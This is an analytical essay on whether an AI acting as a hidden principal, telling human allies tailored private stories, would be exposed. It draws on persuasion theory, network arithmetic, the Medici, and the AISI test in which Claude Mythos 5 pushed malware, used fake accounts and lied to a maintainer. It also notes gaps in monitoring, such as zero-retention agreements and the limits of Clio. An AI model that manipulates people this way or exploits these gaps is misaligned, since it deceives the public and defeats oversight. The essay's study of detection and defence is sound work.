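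The gain also disappears if all three councillors must agree. A lie then succeeds only if it reaches all of them at once, which can happen for at most half of the bad measures, so the shipowner again gets his way only 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 of the time. But private messages help him much more in a large group that decides by simple majority. With 101 voters, he would get his way more than 99 percent of the time with private messages, and still only 2/3 of the time with a public one.

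*Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) proves that a computer can efficiently find the sender's best scheme whenever the sender's payoff depends only on how many people agree, not on who they are.

### What comparing notes does to the vote

The private scheme depends on contradictory stories. When the measure is bad, the shipowner tells two councillors that it is good and the third that it is bad. Suppose he designed his messages assuming that the councillors would not discuss them.

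| What the three councillors do | Chance that the measure passes |
|---|---|
| Hear one public message | 2/3 |
| Hear private messages and keep them to themselves | 5/6 |
| Hear private messages, and two of them compare | 1/2 |
| Hear private messages, and all three pool them | 1/3 |

If all three pool their messages, they always learn whether the measure is good, because only a good measure produces three recommendations. The shipowner would then have done twice as well by speaking publicly.

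A single conversation between two councillors leaves the shipowner worse off than a public message would. If they heard different recommendations, they know the measure is bad and both vote against it. If both were told to support the measure, they become 2/3 sure that it is good. The shipowner now wins a vote on a bad measure only if the two who talked are the two he misled, which happens for 1/4 of bad measures. His overall chance of winning is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2.

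A shipowner who was certain that the three would talk to each other would make a public announcement and accept a 2/3 chance of winning. If he is unsure, private messages are better as long as the chance that all three pool them is below 1/3. He can therefore take a good deal of risk, at least if the worst outcome is losing this one vote. A hidden principal would also lose its other allies if exposed, so it should be more cautious.

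### Clever voters and a sender without a rule

The councillors in this model vote sincerely, meaning that each votes for the measure whenever he thinks it is probably good. A strategic councillor would consider only the cases where his vote changes the outcome. If the measure is good, all three have heard a recommendation and the other two will pass it without him. His vote is decisive only when exactly one other councillor has heard a recommendation, and that happens only when the measure is bad. He should therefore vote against it, even though on his evidence it is as likely to be good as bad.

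*Persuading Strategic Voters* shows that this problem is general. Under the private strategy that works best on sincere voters, voting sincerely is in no voter's interest. Unless the rule is unanimity, a single vote never decides the outcome under the best strategy that avoids the problem. With three councillors, the shipowner would have to win or lose three to nil, so he would again have to give everyone the same message. With five, he could win four to one, and his chance of winning would be 3/4.

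Few councillors are likely to reason like this, and privacy can help a sender even against voters who do. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies majority votes in which supporting the sender's proposal harms the voter personally, for example by annoying the neighbours. The sender gains by writing privately to voters when this harm differs between them, and relies most on the least harmed voters to support a bad proposal. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2021) finds that in a large election a persuader can bring about any outcome it likes "in some equilibrium". This doesn't guarantee the outcome, because the voters might settle into a different equilibrium.

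The assumption that the sender announces a rule and keeps to it is harder to accept for a hidden principal, because its allies do not know that it has a rule or even that it exists. If they trust it completely, it does not need to limit its lies and can do better than 5/6. But if they suspect that it would recommend the measure in any case, its recommendation gives them no information, so they remain 1/3 sure and the measure never passes. An AI adviser might fall between these two cases. It cannot prove that it follows a rule, but a person who has used it for years has some idea of how often its advice turns out well.

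### Two audiences at once

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons examined a speaker who has made no such commitment and whose claims nobody can check. They asked when listeners should believe him, and whether he is more believable when he speaks to both audiences together or to one in private.

Suppose the council has already decided what to do with the bay if the harbour plan fails. It will either close the bay to boats as a reserve or leave it open, and only the shipowner knows which. The birdwatcher will help the shipowner only if he expects a reserve, and the fisherman only if he expects an open bay. Let a man's help be worth 3 to the shipowner if his expectation is correct, but only 1 if it is wrong, since he will leave once he finds out.

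In private, the shipowner gains by promising the birdwatcher a reserve and the fisherman an open bay, whatever the council has decided. Both men can work this out, so neither should believe him. When he speaks to them together, he has to choose one promise. Telling the truth brings him help worth 3 and lying brings him only 1, so he tells the truth, and they have good reason to believe him.

Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because each listener keeps the speaker honest with the other. Their own example is a politician who wants votes from both liberals and conservatives. In general, they add up what the speaker gains or loses by telling the truth to each audience. If the speaker gains from honesty with each audience separately, the speaker must also gain from it in public, because the sum of two gains is a gain. But the speaker can gain from honesty in public even if private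 honesty would benefit the speaker with only one audience, or with neither.

An extra listener can make what a speaker says less reliable, so private speech is not in itself a sign of deceit. A firm may have good reason to be honest with its investors but also want to scare off a possible competitor. If the competitor is listening and matters more to the firm, the investors can no longer trust what they hear. Farrell and Gibbons also mention letters of recommendation, which may be less frank if the subject will read them, and summit talks, which could become posturing if every statement were public.

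A speaker may also do best by saying nothing definite. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will leave if she learns that the other will get it. The boss keeps both by not revealing the choice, much as Britain kept its wartime allies by making promises that each could interpret in its own way.

Their results depend on the claims being impossible to check. *Lobbying with two audiences* looks at a speaker who can prove his statements. Mutual discipline then disappears, and two audiences who would each learn everything in private may learn less in public. An AI that persuades by choosing among true documents may be closer to this case than to that of the shipowner, whose promises can't be verified.

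Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer when someone tells him privately what he could have said in public. They point out that their model is too simple to answer this, because with only two possible truths, the choice of setting could reveal which one holds before the speaker said anything. In practice, the fisherman can test the shipowner's promise by asking him to repeat it in front of the birdwatcher. He can't do this if he has never heard of the birdwatcher, which is one more reason for a hidden principal to keep its allies from learning about each other.

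### Counting the pairs

Whether allies compare their stories depends partly on how many pairs could do so. Ten people form 45 pairs, because each can pair with nine others, which gives 90, and this counts every pair twice. A hundred people form 4,950. In general, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of allies roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Suppose that every pair of allies has contradictory stories, and that each pair in contact independently has a 0.1 percent chance per month of comparing them. This rate is illustrative, since nobody has measured a real one. The chance that no pair compares stories is then 0.999 raised to the number of pairs in contact times the number of months. Ten allies who are all in contact form 45 pairs, so over a year this chance is 0.999 to the power of 540, or about 58 percent, which leaves about a 42 percent chance of at least one comparison.

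| Allies | Pairs in contact | Comparison within a month | Within a year | Within a year, at a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, all acquainted | 45 | 4.4% | 42% | 5% |
| 100, all acquainted | 4,950 | 99.3% | Almost certain | 99.7% |
| 100, few acquainted | 100 | 9.5% | 70% | 11% |

The number of pairs of allies who know each other therefore matters much more than the number of allies. A principal with a hundred allies who are mostly strangers is far safer than one with a hundred allies from the same small town, though at the higher rate even the strangers would probably compare stories within a year.

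A comparison may not lead to exposure. If only one in ten did, the last column would also give the chance of exposure within a year.

A principal can reduce the number of dangerous pairs without losing any allies. A pair is dangerous only if the two people have heard conflicting stories. If the principal tells all the birdwatchers one thing and all the fishermen another, most people will talk mainly to others who heard the same story. Suppose only 10 of the 100 acquainted pairs include one person from each group. The chance of a comparison within a year then falls from 70 percent to 11 percent.

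The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Some groups of people talk freely and others hardly at all, and a principal cannot always tell in advance which kind it has. Suppose half of all groups never compare anything, while in the other half each pair compares at twice the original rate. The average rate is unchanged, but the chance of at least one comparison among a hundred acquainted allies within a month drops from 99 percent to about 50 percent. Comparisons can also set off more comparisons, as they did in the support group that Allan Brooks helped to form. So the first comparison may come later than the table suggests, and many more may follow it quickly.

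### Leaks and comparisons

A better-known calculation, in Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), was meant to show that large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed secret. Grimes assumed that each conspirator has a small, constant chance of leaking the secret and that any single leak exposes the hoax.

To estimate that chance, Grimes used three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's misuse of forensic evidence. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 agency staff and six years of secrecy, which gave his lowest estimate, about four in a million per person per year. The FBI case gave an estimate about 60 times higher. Even at the lowest rate, he calculated, to keep the risk of exposure below 5 percent, no more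 than 2,531 people can share a secret for five years, or 125 for a century.

Within days, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that Grimes's formula worked only if the number of conspirators stayed constant. Grimes (2016) accepted this in *Correction* but kept his main conclusions, which did assume a constant number. Even after the correction, the formula never allows more than one expected leak per year, however many people are involved, so a conspiracy of the entire human race would have a 37 percent chance of surviving its first year. This limit is why his largest imaginary hoaxes all last a little over three years.

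Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes more serious objections. Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many did not. He counted everyone at an institution as a conspirator, including all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, although a few hundred might have been enough to fake a landing. And a leak is often not enough to expose a conspiracy. Several people had described the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but Snowden brought documents. Hagen also quotes the philosopher M. Dentith, who objected that none of the three people who revealed the secrets Grimes studied had been a conspirator.

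Grimes can partly answer the complaint about headcounts. Counting whole staffs in the three real cases lowered his estimated leak rate, which favours the conspirators and offsets at least some of the error from counting whole staffs in the imaginary ones. He has no good answer to the complaint that he sampled only failures. He admits that this may bias his estimate upwards and replies that his other choices were cautious enough to make up for it, but nobody can check this without knowing about the secrets that were kept. Anyone who tried to replace the 0.1 percent in the table with a measured figure would face the same difficulty.

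The two calculations also describe different dangers. Grimes's conspirators know the secret, and any one of them can reveal it. An ally with a private story believes it and has no secret to reveal, and an AI that worked alone would have no human conspirators. The AI is at risk because two honest allies may compare their stories. Going from 100 people to 200 doubles the number who could leak but raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. Grimes's results therefore give little reason to expect that someone would betray a hidden AI, and they don't estimate how soon its allies would compare stories.

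### The Medici and their separate supporters

The political party of Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a banking family who took control of Florence in 1434, had very few ties among its members. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) used a historian's account of the period to map nine kinds of relationship, including marriages, business partnerships and loans, among 92 leading families. On this map, the party looked like a star with the Medici at the centre. Families who had married into the Medici had marriage ties to a median of only two other families on the map, compared with six and a half for families who had married into one group of the Medici's leading opponents.

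The supporters also fell into two groups that had little contact with each other. The Medici married into old patrician families from other parts of the city and did business with "new men", families that had only recently gained the right to hold office and mostly lived nearby. The two groups despised each other. The new men saw the Medici as their champions, while the patricians could tell themselves that their in-laws were only using the new men temporarily. Padgett and Ansell think the two groups hardly ever had the chance to "compare contradictory notes", and that they trusted each other so little that neither should have believed the other anyway.

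The 28 families grouped around the Medici on the map could have formed 378 pairs. If every pair had been in contact and had compared stories at the rate in the table, at least one pair would almost certainly have compared stories within a year. However, the map shows only marriages and business dealings, and people in a walled city must have met more often than it suggests. Mutual contempt may therefore have protected the Medici at least as much as lack of contact did.

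Cosimo seems to have needed few outright lies. Scientia's *Professor John F. Padgett*, a later profile, describes Cosimo as supplying contradictory information to different groups at little risk of discovery. In the original article, Padgett and Ansell put more weight on how little he said. He rarely spoke in public, gave short and obscure answers, and sent petitioners away with a promise to look into the matter. His supporters supplied the contradictory stories. They argue that the network grew out of his opponents' snobbery and their efforts to isolate his family, not from his own design, and that he only later realized what he could do with it.

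The Medici's star-shaped network held together well in a crisis. When Rinaldo Albizzi, the leader of the rival families, told his supporters to bring their troops to a piazza and seize the government, only some came. Those who did looked around, talked it over and began to drift away. The Medici's supporters gathered quickly at the government palace, although Cosimo and his brother were in exile in Venice. Padgett and Ansell blame the Albizzi side's failure on its many connections, which let each family hear conflicting plans from several others of equal rank.

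This is evidence against the idea that isolated allies cannot act together. But the Medici were not a hidden principal. Everyone in Florence knew they led a party, so a supporter who received the call could assume that the others had too. The half-empty piazza also shows that seeing one another helps people act together only if enough of them turn up.

### Why joint action needs more than private reasons

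The voting model leaves out the problem of acting together, because each councillor can vote as he thinks best without needing to know what the others will do. People blocking a road do need to know, since someone who does it alone achieves nothing and may get arrested.

*Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a rabbit alone or join the others in hunting a stag, which is worth more but escapes unless everyone takes part.

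Suppose a rabbit is worth 1, a share of the stag is worth 3, and a hunter who joins a failed stag hunt gets nothing. A hunter should join if he thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that everyone else will. Suppose he is 90 percent sure of each of the others and thinks they decide independently. If he needs ten others, the chance that all of them join is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so he should join. If he needs eleven, the chance falls to about 31 percent, and he should hunt a rabbit instead.

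The other hunters are making the same calculation about him and may have the same doubts, which makes his position even worse. Like the million willing marchers in Michael Chwe's example, the hunters lack common knowledge that all of them are coming.

Public ceremonies can supply this knowledge. The column *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, which quotes Chwe's book *Rational Ritual*, gives the example of a presidential inauguration, where the content matters less than all the spectators knowing that the others are watching too.

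The birdwatcher cannot learn from a private story whether others will come to block the road, but the AI could still promise him that nine others will. If he trusts the AI enough, he may go, as the Medici's supporters did, and so may the others.

But then ten people who were strangers the day before spend an afternoon standing in a road together with nothing to do but talk, and the obvious question is why the others came. They form 45 pairs. If each pair had even a 5 percent chance of comparing stories that afternoon, there would be a 90 percent chance that at least one pair did. The AI could avoid this by giving all ten the same reason to be there, but that reason would be a shared cover cause.

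## The arguments over whether an AI's separate stories would be caught

Nobody knows of an AI that has run a network of human allies, so people who disagree about whether such a network would be caught have to argue from how AI systems work, how people treat them, and a few incidents that resemble parts of the scheme.

### When the adviser also brings the news

A fisherman and a birdwatcher who have been told different stories will compare them only if something brings the two together. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that an AI adviser could prevent such comparisons without physically isolating anyone, because busy people will ask it to decide what deserves their attention. An AI that sorts a politician's mail can leave out an objection, or summarize it so uncharitably that he dismisses it. If he asks for the best case against its advice, it can give him a weak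 one.

The idea predates the systems that would make it possible. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, described an assistant so useful that its owner would read the news only in its summaries. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* argued that slanted selection was already a much bigger problem than fake news.

But an adviser controls only what passes through it. The birdwatcher's neighbour can still mention the fisherman's campaign. The filtering therefore works better the more of an ally's news and conversation goes through one AI. It would probably work better on a politician whose office screens everything than on two men who drink in the same pub.

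The essay on persuasive AIs answers that if someone about to lose his job because of the AI's lie objected to the politician in person, the politician would probably treat this as one argument against many. That may be right when the two are arguing about policy. But the fisherman doesn't have to win an argument about the harbour. Once he mentions what the AI promised him, the birdwatcher can see that it made the two of them different promises.

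The birdwatcher may still side with the AI, because it has so often been right. In the essay's example, the politician ignores the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and he starts listening after his state has to pay $40 million for emergency repairs. When the AI later tells him something false, it looks just like the surprising claims that turned out to be true.

An ally who trusts an adviser with a good record is being reasonable, because the record is good evidence of competence. It is much weaker evidence of the adviser's aims, since an adviser with a hidden aim also has every reason to be accurate about matters such as bridges. The argument from trust is strongest where the ally cannot easily check the claim he is about to act on.

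Some people already defer heavily to chatbots. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Some users asked permission for basic decisions and told the AI that it knew better than they did. Others had it write their romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

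Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though that could still mean hundreds in every million. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which the researchers saw a moderate or severe risk, so complaints are a poor way to find people who like the advice that is misleading them.

However, ratings capture only how people felt at the time. Some users who had sent AI-written messages regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". An ally might also come to doubt a story after acting on it, but by then the harbour vote may be over.

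### True stories and guilty silence

If both stories are true and compatible, comparing them may reveal nothing wrong. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. An AI could falsely tell them that the forest is degraded scrubland. Without saying anything false about the forest, it could also press them to put the economy first, or draft a public comment that does not express what they think. Two people who compared such comments might find both sensible. Each would learn more by comparing the comment with their own opinion, as Mrs. Barr did when the Wisconsin Communist secretary rewrote her speech.

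However, a hidden principal that sticks to the truth cannot promise one man a reserve and the other an open bay, and it can recruit only people who already have a real reason to do what it wants. Honest-looking stories are therefore safest when the ally might have agreed to the request anyway. The AI will have to invent more as requests go further against his interests.

Allies who have done something improper have another reason not to compare stories. An official who has left a permit application in a drawer could lose his job if he explains why, so he may keep quiet even after he stops believing the AI.

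Guilt can also make people talk. Competition authorities exploit this by offering leniency to the first cartel member who confesses. The offer works because each member fears that another will confess first. The official has no such fear, because he thinks he acted alone, but his silence protects the principal only until somebody investigates the delay. When he is asked about the missing application, blaming the AI is an obvious excuse, and he may have the conversation on his phone to prove it.

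### Asking a second AI

Describing his story to another company's chatbot led Allan Brooks to stop believing it. In July 2026, a second opinion also helped stop Claude Mythos 5 when it tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, caught the attack and warned the maintainer of the myNetwork project that a proposed change contained malware. The AI altered the code, claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It then used a second account, which it had also created, to say that a separate review had found the change helpful.

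Demir began to doubt his conclusion when two apparent users opposed him. He ran the code on an isolated system and asked Claude to help him evaluate it. The evaluation confirmed that he had been right, and the maintainer refused the change.

Mythos 5 is a Claude model, so one Claude helped expose what another had written. A second AI evidently does not have to come from a different company. It was enough that the Claude Demir consulted had no part in the attack and could examine the code. This check would fail if every copy of a model shared the same hidden aim, for example because a foreign government had tampered with its training, a possibility the essay on persuasive AIs raises. The ally would then need a model without that aim.

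The essay on persuasive AIs adds that a second AI must want to expose the first and have the chance to do so. Having the chance may be the harder condition to meet, because an ally has to think of asking the second AI and has to show it the original request rather than a summary the first AI wrote for him.

The birdwatcher also has to ask the right question. Demir's question had an answer that anyone could find in the code. If the birdwatcher asks a second AI whether the harbour threatens the nests, it will correctly say yes. He would learn more by asking what the first AI had left out, or who else would benefit if he followed its advice, but even an honest AI could only guess that the shipowner would.

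According to the essay, people probably would not respond sensibly to two AIs that disagree. They might settle on a favourite, or stop trusting AI altogether and lose out to competitors who still use it. But people can check one important request without distrusting everything. Demir used an AI for his own checking. An official could let his adviser write all his letters and still get a second opinion before shelving a permit.

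Demir stopped the attack and refuted one of the AI's claims, but he did not discover who was behind it. He told Reuters he had not realized the accounts arguing with him belonged to an AI.

### Conversations in one company's hands

AISI connected the accounts through its own records. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour. Staff then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs, using automated scanning and human experts, and found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) dates the first public disclosure to 4 August, well before the fuller analyses of October.

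The Record reports that the AI's reasoning in the transcripts showed it timing its fake endorsements to look like independent feedback, which the public posts could not reveal. But AISI was alerted by unusual traffic, not by anyone reading a conversation as it happened. Only then did its staff know what to look for, much as Facebook did with the Russian pages. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

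A company that serves millions of people could in principle search its users' conversations without waiting for an alert. Anthropic has a tool called Clio for studying how people use Claude. A language model first describes each conversation briefly, for instance by the task the user wanted done. The tool groups conversations with similar descriptions, and another model summarizes each group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, explains that the grouping is meant to let analysts learn broad patterns without seeing anything about individuals. For safety investigations, Anthropic relaxes some of these protections so that a few authorized employees can trace a group back to particular accounts.

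*Clio* (2024) describes a case in which many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules alone, but after the Clio tool grouped them, investigators found that the accounts were coordinated and removed the accounts. The deception came from users rather than the AI, but the case shows that a machine can compare conversations in a way that no single listener could.

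Finding tailored stories would be harder, because the tool groups similar conversations. It would probably put the birdwatcher's talk about nests and the fisherman's talk about moorings in different groups. It might group them together if the model described what each user was being encouraged to do instead of what he had asked about. Even then, a handful of allies among millions of users would hardly stand out. *Clio* states that the tool is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious, and that it cannot detect what people do after they close the chat.

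Privacy rules limit the search further. Sharma and colleagues could study only single transcripts, so they could not follow a person who came to rely on the AI over several months. Anthropic also leaves some organizations out of its safety analysis, including trusted ones with "zero retention" agreements. Organizations that do sensitive work have the most reason to want such an agreement, and their employees may be the people a hidden principal would most like to recruit.

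These rules have good reasons. A company that searched everyone's private conversations for signs of a common purpose would find many honest campaigns and could seriously harm dissidents.

One company must also hold both conversations for the records to expose anything. If the birdwatcher and the fisherman use different companies' chatbots, or one of them runs a model on a home computer, as James planned to, nobody can compare their stories without their help. The company must also be willing to look. If the hidden principal is the company itself, or someone who controls its systems, the company has the least reason to search the records, even though they are the best evidence.

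Outside investigators can help catch an AI's separate stories. After incidents in which Claude had been connected to the internet by mistake, Anthropic agreed to give the evaluation group METR access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. But this was an inquiry into known incidents, and a standing right to search for unknown ones would be much more intrusive.

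### What the copies need to remember

The essay on persuasive AIs concedes that mass persuasion is harder when copies of an AI have no shared memory. This concession is more useful to people trying to notice the persuasion than it may appear, because contradictory stories are risky for the AI whether or not its copies share a memory.

Without a shared record of who heard what, no copy of the AI can prepare its listener for a conflict with what another copy has promised. But an investigator who found that record could discover the separate stories without waiting for any allies to meet and compare them.

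During AISI's tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The agents cooperated without a built-in way to communicate, so the lack of one is not much of a safeguard. But the messages also gave AISI direct evidence of the cooperation.

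An AI needs no such notes if its stories are true and it never has to time one ally's actions to fit another's. Every copy could then nudge its own listener in the same direction without any information about the others. The chatbots that told so many people they had been chosen for a great mission also did so without coordinating. The difficulty would return if the principal's interests changed, because every copy would have to be told to argue for the harbour instead.

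The concession is a strong point against an AI that makes conflicting promises or directs a complicated plan, but a much weaker one against an AI that gives thousands of people the same slight push.

### Patterns in what people do

Even if an AI's allies act for different reasons, outsiders can see what their actions have in common. In the harbour story, the planning office might receive an objection about nests, a petition about moorings and a complaint about noise, while an application goes missing. A reporter could notice that all of this delays the same harbour, and ask who gains from the delay, without having read any of the private conversations.

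Schroeder and colleagues recommend a similar approach for social media, in which platforms look for accounts whose behaviour is too well coordinated to be independent, whatever they post. Platforms would not have to decide which opinions are true, and the method would work even if every story were accurate.

But honest opposition can look the same. A harbour may really disturb birds, boats and sleep, and people often object all at once because the council has set a deadline. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns also come in bursts.

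Invented figures show how serious the problem of false positives can be. Suppose one local campaign in a thousand has a hidden principal (someone secretly steering it), and a test flags 90 percent of these but also 1 percent of honest campaigns. Out of 100,000 campaigns, the test would correctly flag 90 of the 100 with hidden principals and wrongly flag 999 honest ones. Only about one in twelve flagged campaigns (90 out of 1,089) would have a hidden principal.

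A suspicious pattern therefore justifies looking for records, but not accusing the birdwatcher. False accusations are also harmful, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could use them to discredit real users as bots.

The pattern is much stronger evidence when people do things that their stated reasons do not explain. If the birdwatcher, the fisherman and the householder all withdraw their objections in the week the shipowner buys out his rival, it is hard to believe that they changed their minds independently. But somebody has to collect the actions in one place to notice the pattern. The planning office does this for objections, but nobody keeps a comparable file of favours, introductions and unanswered letters.

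### A crowd that does not exist

An AI might avoid some of these problems by going back to a shared cause and inventing most of its supporters. Schroeder and colleagues call the result a synthetic consensus. AI personas join many communities, imitate how their members talk and like one another's posts, until the real members think nearly everyone agrees. The researchers argue that people are influenced more by what their peers seem to believe than by evidence.

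A crowd of this kind would give the birdwatcher fellow believers, which a private story lacks. Two accounts were enough to make Demir doubt something he had understood correctly.

But a crowd that speaks in public brings back much of the exposure that private stories were meant to avoid, because anyone can save its posts. When the shipowner changes his mind, his crowd must either reverse its position publicly or keep campaigning against him.

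The AI would still have an easier time than the Comintern. Its personas have no reputation to lose, as Harry Pollitt did, and it could retire the old ones over several months while introducing new ones with different opinions. The most advanced AI swarms that Schroeder and Badji describe would even revise their own intermediate objectives. The real people who had joined would be harder to manage, because they would still oppose the harbour and some would wonder what had happened to the personas they had befriended.

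A private story can fail without endangering the rest, but invented supporters who praise each other in public can also expose one another, because an investigator who identifies one can check the accounts it interacted with. Schroeder, Marcus and Kunst write in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that they want systems in which a whole network collapses "like a house of cards" once someone detects a single bot. They present this as a goal, and the University of Zurich's 34 Reddit accounts suggest that it is some way off.

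The AI could instead show each ally a different crowd. The birdwatcher might belong to an online group of bird lovers in which he is the only human. Outsiders would not see the group, so its views could change without their noticing. The deception could fail if he suggests that the group meet for a walk. The AI could make excuses for its personas, and plenty of people have online friends they never meet, but a group whose other members can never come would seem strange.

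Schroeder and colleagues suggest making it easier for people to prove they are real, perhaps through verified but anonymous accounts. They do not think this would be enough, because millions of people lack identification and criminals can hijack verified accounts.

Invented supporters also can't block a road. The AI might draw real people there by promising a crowd, but those who came would see how many others had come, as Rinaldo Albizzi's supporters did in the piazza. If three people turned up where the AI had promised three hundred, they would have reason to discuss what it had told them.

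### One official or a whole town

If the shipowner needs only the official who handles harbour permits, most of the arguments for expecting discovery no longer apply. The official has no second ally to compare stories with, and one missing application is not a pattern. The official may have doubts or consult another AI, and a company may still have a record of the conversation, but nobody has a particular reason to look for it.

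The best protection in such a case is to check what the person does, regardless of what he was told. The maintainer of myNetwork was well placed in this way because he could accept or refuse the change. The plan failed because the code was public and a stranger read it. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A permit office can make vigilance more reliable by having a second clerk review every overdue application. The second clerk doesn't need to know whether the first was persuaded, bribed or forgetful.

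Persuading one important person may also take more people than it seems. The politician in the essay on persuasive AIs turns against his longtime adviser partly because other people seem to confirm what the AI says. One of them, his chief of staff, sees him all the time, so their stories have to match. The adviser also works close by and can defend himself. A smaller request, such as forwarding a document, doesn't need other people to back it up and gives nobody a reason to object.

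Members of a movement have to meet, so they could compare the separate stories an AI had told them. An AI that wanted a movement would therefore need a shared cause, which it might later have to reverse in public.

An intermediate case is a plan that needs a few dozen people who never meet, each doing something small and lawful. One writes to the council, another recommends a consultant, and a third decides not to bid for a contract. A second clerk would approve all of it, and a second AI would probably rate each step as reasonable. Only someone who could read many of the conversations together would have much chance of seeing what they had in common, and privacy rules exist largely to prevent such reading.
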